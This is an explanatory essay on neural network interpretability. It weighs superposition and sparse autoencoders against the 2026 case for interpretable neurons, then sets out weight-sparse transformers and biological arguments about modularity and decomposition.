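When several features are active, the network adds their pairs together. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the products. If only A is active, the stored numbers are (1, 0), and reading A gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Reading B gives 1 × −0.5 + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, although B is not active. This unwanted reading is called interference, and it disappears if the next layer turns negative totals into zero.

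| Active features | Stored numbers | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The method works perfectly when only one feature is active. When two are active, each registers at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rarely the features are active. If each is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, an active feature coincides with at least one other only about 2 percent of the time (1 − 0.99²). If each is active half the time, this rises to 75 percent.

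Larger networks have much more room for this. In a list of 1,000 numbers, two directions chosen at random typically interfere by only about 0.03. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argues that a fully trained network with rare features would be inefficient if it avoided superposition altogether. If the two stored numbers in the example are the activations of two neurons, the first neuron responds to all three features, so naming it after one of them would be misleading.

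### Learning the parts with a second network

Researchers who accept this account can't read features off the neurons, so they train a sparse autoencoder to find the directions. It takes the model's activity *x*, a list of numbers, and turns it into a much longer list of feature activations *f*, most of which should be zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

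loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction, and *x̂* is the rebuilt activity. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features, with a strength *λ* that the researcher sets. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* over many recorded activations to minimize the loss. The researcher also holds each column of *D* at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *D*. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

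Because of the penalty, an autoencoder with spare features tends to learn one for any common combination of features, whether or not the model ever uses the combination as a unit. In the example above, A and B together produce (0.5, 0.87), which has a length of 1. Describing this as "A and B" incurs a penalty of 2*λ*. If the autoencoder adds a new feature that points in exactly that direction, the penalty falls to *λ*.

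Larger autoencoders often split a feature into several narrower ones. Researchers can use this to choose a level of detail, but it also means that the list of parts depends on the autoencoder size they picked. One feature can also absorb another. Suppose a model represents both "begins with S" and the word "short". Every "short" begins with S, so the autoencoder can add the S direction to its feature for "short" and activate that feature alone instead of both. The S feature then seems to detect words beginning with S but misses "short", and a researcher reading its top examples would have no reason to suspect this.

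The rebuilt activity is also imperfect, and small errors can make the model much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that converting the loss in performance into compute is hard to do well, and guessed that the tool could be useful anyway.

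In March 2025 Nanda's team published the test in which autoencoder features were worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. In December *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team could measure its progress. The harmful-requests test removed one of the main practical reasons for preferring autoencoder features, but it doesn't show that they are the wrong parts.

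### The case for going back to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped find the original evidence for superposition. The 2020 paper *Zoom In* showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

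In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1, a network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but changed the architecture in ways that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the problem, because he fixed it without adding any.

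Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. We would expect a different result if having too few neurons makes a network combine unrelated things in the same neuron, because the smallest versions would then do this the most.

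He explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron learns to detect one pattern and then others, each building on an earlier one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have a positive or negative activation, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's automated project rated about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and when Anthropic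 researchers scored the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, the median score was 0.

These numbers come from different models and standards, so they don't measure an improvement from 2 to 90 percent. Cammarata says the 90 percent depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what is regarded as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as the open model Kimi K3. But testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether such methods work on closed models.

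### Testing the descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) quantified the essay's claims about language models by studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Loss rose 2.9 percent when the group kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of the activations in the experts the router chose.

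OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that doubling a language model's training compute lowers its loss by about 3.4 percent. By that rule, a 2.9 percent rise in loss is equivalent to training with a little over half the compute, and later estimates would put that fraction lower. The rise is not negligible, but it looks much better than Bushnaq's 2024 figures for autoencoders.

Tigges and colleagues investigated how many functions a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, as well as listing the texts that activate it. They sorted these connections into groups they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for "tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

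AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, which the group tested in three ways:

- Given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a simulation could repair.
- Models used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

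The 95 percent figure is the least impressive of these results, because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of the others. The judge would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case. A bad description is much less likely to produce a passage that beats 10 billion tokens. The simulation test is also demanding, since it requires predicting the right activation strength at each token, but it covers only strong activations.

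Other groups had reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They then built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons, without the kind of substitute network that Anthropic's attribution graphs rely on.

### One job with many triggers

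In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, suggest another reason why neurons looked worse than they are. Researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap studied what it adds to the model's output when it fires.

One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the answer on two prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the Gospel of John. The topics seem unrelated, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires did not reveal the connection. Like the enzyme in phenylketonuria, the neuron seems to have several unrelated roles until someone finds out what it does.

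In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

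Superposition may also be real in one part of a model and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer, but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream has to hold everything that later layers might need, so compression is more useful there. If the neurons also used superposition, the interference would add up, and correcting it would probably use more resources than the compression saved. If Linsefors is right, the geometry of the three features is sound, and researchers were wrong mainly about where it applies. Sparse autoencoders would then still be useful for the residual stream, which has no neurons to study instead.

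### What the critics dispute

The essay drew excited praise and some sharp criticism, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises from reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. But a year earlier, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he had called the field's pace of innovation "incredible" and regretted how often outsiders dismiss it.

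It was fair to call the essay a "hunch" in October, and Cammarata himself called it a working hypothesis. The word is less fair to the companion paper, which appeared about three weeks later. The other half of Potts's objection still stands, because an explanation by decomposition has to show how the neurons together produce the behaviour as well as what each neuron does.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, which counts neurons that someone can label. Similarly, biologists had a nearly complete list of yeast's genes by 1996 but were still discovering what many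 of those genes do together twenty years later.

Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. His team had already concluded that progress depends on solving practical problems, and a better choice of parts helps with that only if it leads to better tools. The early evidence on tools is mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features had much the same weakness. But the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and required no training.

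Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far. He says the news has limits and does not amount to a full solution, and he accepts that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Counting the neurons in 23 models

The 2.9 percent figure came from a single model. In late November, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

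The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in all four families of dense models (those without experts). In Gemma 3 it dropped from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
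|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Reading a description of every neuron that the largest Gemma 3 needs for one token would take 33 days without a break, at ten seconds per description. A particular answer may depend on far fewer neurons, because many of them presumably keep the sentence grammatical or do other routine work. Still, a full explanation of what the model does at one token would have more parts than the list of genetic variants associated with height.

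The group also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, intact and excluded it from their count. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 percent to stay within the same loss.

The group also tested whether the router makes neurons in experts seem unusually selective, meaning that only a few kinds of token activate them strongly. The router sorts tokens before they reach the experts, so an expert for computer code, for example, receives little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The group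 hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

These results concern how many parts a model uses, so they don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, and a person could still give each one a clear label. The title *LLMs are not already clean* therefore goes further than the results. The group plans a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure directly.

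### An experiment that could settle it

The most basic disagreement is about why different things share a neuron. If superposition is responsible, a network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so the things that share a neuron should often be unrelated. If Cammarata is right, they should nearly always be related, because one developed from the other.

Researchers could train the same small language model several times from different random starting weights and list the concepts that share a neuron in each. They would mix these real pairs with pairs drawn at random from different neurons, then ask raters who don't know which is which to judge how related the concepts in each pair are. They would also need to train narrower and wider versions of the model. Under superposition, narrowing the model should produce more unrelated pairs, while on Cammarata's account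 it should produce broader concepts, as it did in his image networks. Finding the same pairs across training runs wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because superposition works best for features that rarely occur together and so could also favour certain pairs.

Even a clear result would not show whether neurons or autoencoder features make better parts for explanations. To decide that, researchers would have to test both methods on the same model and behaviours, with the same number of parts, and record each method's predictions for interventions that nobody has tried. They should test random directions the same way as a control. Some interventions should change several parts at once, because good descriptions of individual neurons could correctly predict the effect of removing each one and still fail if the model relies on combinations. One method might well do better on facts and the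 other on grammar, or neurons might do better inside the MLPs and learned features in the residual stream.

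## Why would evolution or training produce separable parts?

Even an accurate label for every neuron would not explain a network if each neuron's effect depended on thousands of others. Decomposition works only if researchers can study a few parts at a time without losing much. Many biological systems allow this, and biologists have developed theories and run experiments to explain why. Some of the pressures they point to are missing from neural network training.

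### Nearly separate parts

The economist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if its subsystems interact weakly but not negligibly. His example is a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room will have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms will still differ. After a few days, the whole building will be at one temperature.

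Over a few hours, each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others. Over several days the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon thought that very few conceivable systems have this property, but that it is common in nature.

Weak connections can still matter if there are enough of them. Suppose a part receives two inputs of strength 1 from its own group and three of strength 0.05 from outside. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 2.15, and ignoring the outside inputs leaves out 7 percent of the total. With 297 outside inputs of the same strength, the total is 16.85, and ignoring them leaves out 88 percent. A diagram of the strongest connections would look just as convincing in both cases, because each outside connection is still only a twentieth as strong as an inside one.

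The loss is smaller if the outside inputs have random signs, because most of them cancel. The sum of *n* such inputs is typically about √*n* times the size of one input, rather than *n* times. For 297 inputs of size 0.05, this is 17.2 × 0.05 = 0.86. The table shows the outside share of the total when the outside inputs push in the same direction as the group's own.

| Outside inputs | Sum if all signs match | Share of the total | Typical sum with random signs | Share of the total |
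|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | 7% | 0.09 | 4% |
| 297 | 14.85 | 88% | 0.86 | 30% |

It takes only 40 outside inputs to equal the group's own two inputs if their signs match, compared with about 1,600 if their signs are random. But training does not choose signs at random, so a network could learn weak connections that cancel on most prompts and add up on a few. A researcher who checked only the average prompt would miss them.

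In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson describe decomposition as a useful strategy that can fail, because it assumes that the system divides into parts that each have their own function. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, describes how scientists tend to revise their explanations. They often begin by crediting one part with a whole ability, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed speech to one area of the brain. Later they divide the ability among several parts that work in sequence, and then they often discover feedback between those parts.

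According to Bechtel, decomposition can survive that last discovery if the parts have "first-order independence", meaning that researchers can say what each part does even though other parts adjust how it does it. For example, one map of the macaque's visual system has 32 brain regions and about 300 sets of connections, roughly a third of those possible, yet some regions mainly process colour and others shape or movement.

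This condition is looser than Simon's, since parts can have strong connections and still do different jobs. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, defends taking them apart but argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity for them. In neural networks, too, the number and strength of connections aren't enough to determine whether decomposition will work. Researchers also have to check whether a part keeps doing the same job when the activity around it changes.

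### Two watchmakers

Simon also offered a reason why evolution would produce systems with separable parts. In his parable, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

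If the phone rings once for every hundred parts added, Tempus has about a 43 in a million chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of finishing a watch he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation gives about 2,000 times, because Tempus adds 2.3 million parts per finished watch on average and Hora about 1,170. Either way, complex systems appear much sooner if they can form from smaller systems that are already stable.

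Simon didn't take the number seriously as an estimate for biology. The parable explains only why organisms have units within units. It doesn't show that a person could understand those units, or that each has a single function.

### Patterns in a bacterium's wiring

A more direct way to look for structure is to map which genes control which. Uri Alon, the systems biologist whose group tested the model of bacterial chemotaxis, did this in a textbook on the design of biological circuits. *Book Review*, a 2019 post on the second edition by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes a network of 424 *E. coli* genes with 519 connections between them.

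If the network's 519 connections were random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of leading from a gene back to itself, and we would expect about 1.2 self-regulating genes. The real network has 40. Biologists call a pattern that occurs much more often than it would by chance a network motif.

Another motif is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X controls gene Y, and both control gene Z. We would expect about 1.7 of these by chance, but the real network has 42. Each of the three connections can activate or repress, so there are eight types of loop, but two types account for 80 percent of the 42.

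A feed-forward loop can filter out brief signals and still switch off promptly when a longer one ends. Suppose X activates Y, Z needs both X and Y, and Y takes ten minutes to build up. If a signal switches X on for five minutes, Y never reaches the level that Z needs, so Z stays off. If the signal lasts half an hour, Z switches on after ten minutes and off again as soon as the signal ends.

If Y represses Z instead, the loop produces a pulse. X switches Z on at once, and ten minutes later there is enough Y to switch Z off. Self-regulation is also useful, for example for adjusting how fast a gene responds.

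### Wentworth's argument and the selection objection

Wentworth once argued that we have no reason to expect understandable structure in organisms or neural networks, because nothing designed them to be understood. He recalls a biologist who used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit and showed it to an engineer, who refused to analyse it for the same reason. Alon's book helped change Wentworth's mind.

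Besides the motifs, Wentworth argues that cells have to work reliably even though the numbers of their molecules vary by chance, and that few designs can do this. A cell might have 20 percent more receptors than usual. If the receptors only activated a signalling molecule, the signal would be too strong. In many real circuits the receptor also deactivates the molecule, so both rates rise by 20 percent and the balance between them doesn't change. Wentworth concludes that the need for robustness will force a system into one of a few designs that people can understand.

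He later extended this to machine learning. He expects a system that pursues goals in a structured environment to have parts that reflect that structure, whether the system was produced by evolution or training. Neural networks should then contain modules that people who know the environment can recognise.

One commenter objected that a textbook contains only the mechanisms biologists have managed to understand, so we may learn little from it about the others, such as whatever in John von Neumann's brain let him found a new field of mathematics. Another applied the objection to the network map, arguing that the known part will look simpler than the whole because biologists find simple connections more easily than tangled ones. A third pointed out that spaghetti code isn't random, even though its parts depend on each other in complicated ways.

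Wentworth replied that there will always be systems nobody has understood yet, but that doesn't make them impossible to understand. A failed attempt is evidence that a system is opaque, but how much depends on who tried and how hard. He accepted that opaque systems exist and gave cryptography as an example. But he had called many systems opaque, in several fields, and had usually been wrong.

Wentworth is right that a mystery may be temporary, but that doesn't answer the objection that we can't infer from successes collected in a textbook what share of systems people can understand. His own record has a similar weakness. Somebody can disprove his claim that a system is opaque by explaining the system, but, as he says himself, nobody can know for certain that the claim is true. A fairer test would choose the systems before anyone knew how the research would turn out. Drug trials come closer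 to this, and most of the programmes that reach them fail, though not always because biologists misunderstood the disease.

The motif counts are better evidence than the textbook's success stories because they cover every known connection in the network. They are too far from chance for a few missing connections to matter, although a strong bias in which connections biologists find could still distort them. The motifs also explain only a modest part of the network, since the 42 feed-forward loops have three connections each and so contain at most 126 of the 519. Someone who knows that three genes form a filter also still has to find out what the cell is filtering.

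The argument from robustness holds up best. Alon's book describes a computer search through many possible ways for chemical signals to lay out an embryo's body reliably despite noise. The designs that worked fell within a few small regions of the search space, and all used much the same mechanism. The researchers did not pick these designs for being easy to understand, so the selection objection doesn't apply to them. But the argument covers only functions that have to withstand this kind of noise.

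### Changing goals and costly connections

Simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs, like the circuit that the engineer refused to analyse. If real organisms are more modular, the simulations must lack something. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Alon tested one possible missing factor by evolving logic circuits on a computer. With a fixed goal, the circuits worked but were not modular. The researchers then changed the goal every 20 generations, keeping most of its subgoals each time. For example, a circuit might first have to check whether *x* differs from *y* and *z* differs from *w*, and later whether at least one of the two pairs differs.

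When the goal switched between "and" and "or" combinations of the same two comparisons, the circuits became modular and reached a given level of performance much faster. A circuit that makes the two comparisons separately needs only a small change at the end when the goal switches, while a tangled one may need rebuilding. This works only if successive goals share components, because otherwise there are no parts to reuse.

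Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested a different cause in 2013, keeping the networks' goal fixed. They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an image and report whether both were present. They selected some networks only for performance, and others for both performance and low connection costs. After 25,000 generations, the networks selected for both were significantly more modular.

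Both experiments show that a pressure can produce modularity in small simulated systems, but not which pressure mattered in living things. Connections clearly take up space and energy in the brain, but Wentworth doubts that the pressure to limit them explains modularity throughout biology.

Pressure to keep activity low can also separate the parts. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that brain cells tend to represent one variable each because they can't fire at a negative rate and because firing uses energy. Suppose two neurons represent two variables, each between −1 and 1. Each neuron can represent one variable, or one can represent the sum and the other the difference. Either way, each neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep its rate from going below zero. The table compares the energy each option uses, assuming energy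 is the average squared firing rate, added over both neurons.

| Values that occur | One variable per neuron | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination equally often | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Only combinations whose sizes add up to 1 or less | 2.33 | 1.33 |

When all combinations occur, both variables are sometimes extreme at once, so mixed neurons need a higher baseline and use 75 percent more energy than separate ones. In the second row, the variables are never extreme together, and mixing uses less energy. The same pressure can therefore favour either separate or mixed neurons, depending on the data. Whittington and Dorrell also report that penalising the length of connections makes similar neurons cluster together, but they describe their general thesis as "a long way from substantiated".

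### Forcing a language model to be sparse

If pressure to have fewer connections encourages separable parts, researchers could apply it to a language model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could take input from very few others.

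They trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

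The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit in a sparse model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens the average is only 0.01, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

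Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. For a given total number of weights, making more of them zero makes the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the group could not keep the circuits clear beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes this as a challenge.

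Leo Gao, the first author, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special model is a downside of the method. The group therefore also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, and trained maps to translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

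### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and again found smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. But the search also found a circuit for a task the model had never learned, which was to predict "when" after sentences about a girl and "is" after sentences about a boy. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, while the real task of choosing "she" or "he" took about 10 nodes.

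Drori also studied sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender, as it should, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Those circuits used the second rule, which the model can't have been relying on.

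Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. He switched parts off completely instead of holding them at their average because this gave smaller circuits. He now suspects that using averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the task of choosing "she" or "he" required around 100 nodes. The 16-fold difference may survive a stricter search, but finding out would require repeating the comparison.

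In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when that weight matters. They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. To count as good, a rule had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance on new text while applying to no more than half of that text.

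By their strictest measure, 15 percent of the nonzero weights passed in Gao's model and 9.6 percent in Drori's, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights failed even in the better model. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

Removing weights after training takes much less compute but seems to help less. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) deleted 70 or 90 percent of the weights of a vision transformer, an image classifier, and retrained it to recover its accuracy. Zhang then used an algorithm to divide the neurons into groups and compared the connection strength between groups with that in a shuffled copy of the network. The difference, which is larger in a more modular network, rose from 0.27 with no weights deleted to 0.54 with 70 percent deleted and 1.03 with 90 percent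 deleted.

The circuits for recognising particular kinds of object, such as alligators, contained 15 percent of the nodes in the dense model and slightly more in the pruned ones. The weights had become more modular, but each decision still involved as many parts as before. This was a different kind of network from Gao's, but when the model was made sparse may matter more. A model that is sparse during training has to learn a method that needs few connections, while a model pruned after training can keep most of the method it already has.

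Researchers can also limit activity rather than connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. A language model given a description of a neuron was right 87 percent of the time about whether that neuron would respond to a text, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an equally capable dense model and 50 percent for guessing. In tests on 15 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's prediction.

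This restriction also took less compute. The group estimates that making layers 2.3 times as wide compensates for reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8. But each of these circuits explains a single prediction, while Gao's cover a whole task. The group also tested the trade-off only on tiny models and simple stories.

### How training differs from evolution

A mutation that improves one function often harms another. Modularity limits this harm, which makes improvements easier to evolve. Such protection is less necessary in gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks, because each adjustment to the weights already accounts for harm to other tasks.

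In Simon's example, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly needs 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one by one in about 500 attempts. Blind search thus succeeds only if the parts of the problem can be solved separately. Gradient descent gets a signal for every parameter even when the right value of one depends on all the others, so it can find solutions whose parts aren't separable. It also never has to assemble a network from stable pieces, as Simon's watchmaker Hora did with his watches, because the network is complete from the start.

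A cell uses resources to make and maintain connections, but an ordinary neural network has all its connections from the beginning, and the computer does the same work whether a weight is large or almost zero. Many developers add a penalty called weight decay, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose ten neurons carry the same signal. Reading it from one of them with a weight of 1 adds 1² = 1 to that sum. Reading it from all ten with weights of 0.1 has the same effect but adds 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Weight decay can therefore encourage many weak connections, which make it risky to ignore everything outside a group of neurons.

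Training also lacks most of the molecular noise that Wentworth's argument from robustness relies on. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, partly substitutes for this noise, but it may favor backup parts as much as clean designs.

It is harder to say whether training has anything like Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. A language model learns many tasks that share components, such as grammar and arithmetic, which could favour reusable parts. But these tasks are usually mixed together throughout training, so the model can reach one compromise that works for all of them. The circuits in the 2005 experiment had to adapt again each time the goal changed.

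Ordinary training still produces some modularity. Zhang's vision transformer was already more modular than its shuffled copies before any pruning.

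## Does full access to a neural network remove biology's obstacles?

Training may produce parts that are less separable than those evolution produces, but researchers have much better access to a network than biologists have to a cell. Anyone with a model's weights can read every value it calculates, change any one of them exactly, and run the same prompt again with everything else unchanged. They can also change the architecture and retrain the model, as Olsson and colleagues did to test what induction heads do.

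Biologists usually have to destroy a cell to measure all its messenger RNA, so they can't measure the same cell with and without a working gene. They compare groups of cells instead, and even genetically identical cells contain different numbers of each molecule. Knocking out a gene may also change the activity of the cell's other genes, while a network's weights stay the same during an ablation.

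Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that understanding networks "remains elusive". They compare it to biology, where someone who knew every reaction in every cell of the body and the structure of every relevant molecule would still need an explanation. They describe an explanation as a kind of compression, a short account from which someone could predict further observations. A complete record of a network's activity is too long to be such an account. Compression alone isn't enough either, because a zipped file is no easier to understand than the original.

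Full access does let researchers test an explanation more strictly once they have one. Two people can both work out that 37 + 45 = 82, one by adding 7 + 5 = 12 and 30 + 40 = 70, the other by adding 40 + 45 = 85 and subtracting 3. You can tell who used which method from their intermediate numbers, but not from their answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations of networks in the same way, by how closely the values an explanation gives for each layer match the network's actual values. Biologists can rarely check every step like this. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people can understand the network's method, which they treat as a conjecture.

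### How a biologist would fix a radio

Two well-known thought experiments apply a biologist's methods to a machine that engineers already understand, to see what those methods would reveal. Researchers later carried out one of them. The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. When he set up his laboratory, researchers were finding new components of the process almost weekly, and he worried that nothing would be left to discover. An older colleague told him that fields like this tend to reach a stage where models that seemed complete fail and most of the expected wonder drugs don't work.

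In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines biologists who don't know how a radio works. They buy many identical radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time or shoot metal particles at them to see what breaks. One laboratory finds that the radio goes silent without its long extendable antenna. Another finds that the part that matters is a rod inside the case. They disagree until somebody discovers a switch between FM and AM. Its setting determines which of the two antennas the radio needs.

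All these findings are correct, but they wouldn't help much with a radio whose parts are intact but whose settings are wrong. An engineer could fix it because a circuit diagram gives the components' values as well as their connections. Lazebnik thought biology needed a similarly precise language in place of its diagrams of arrows.

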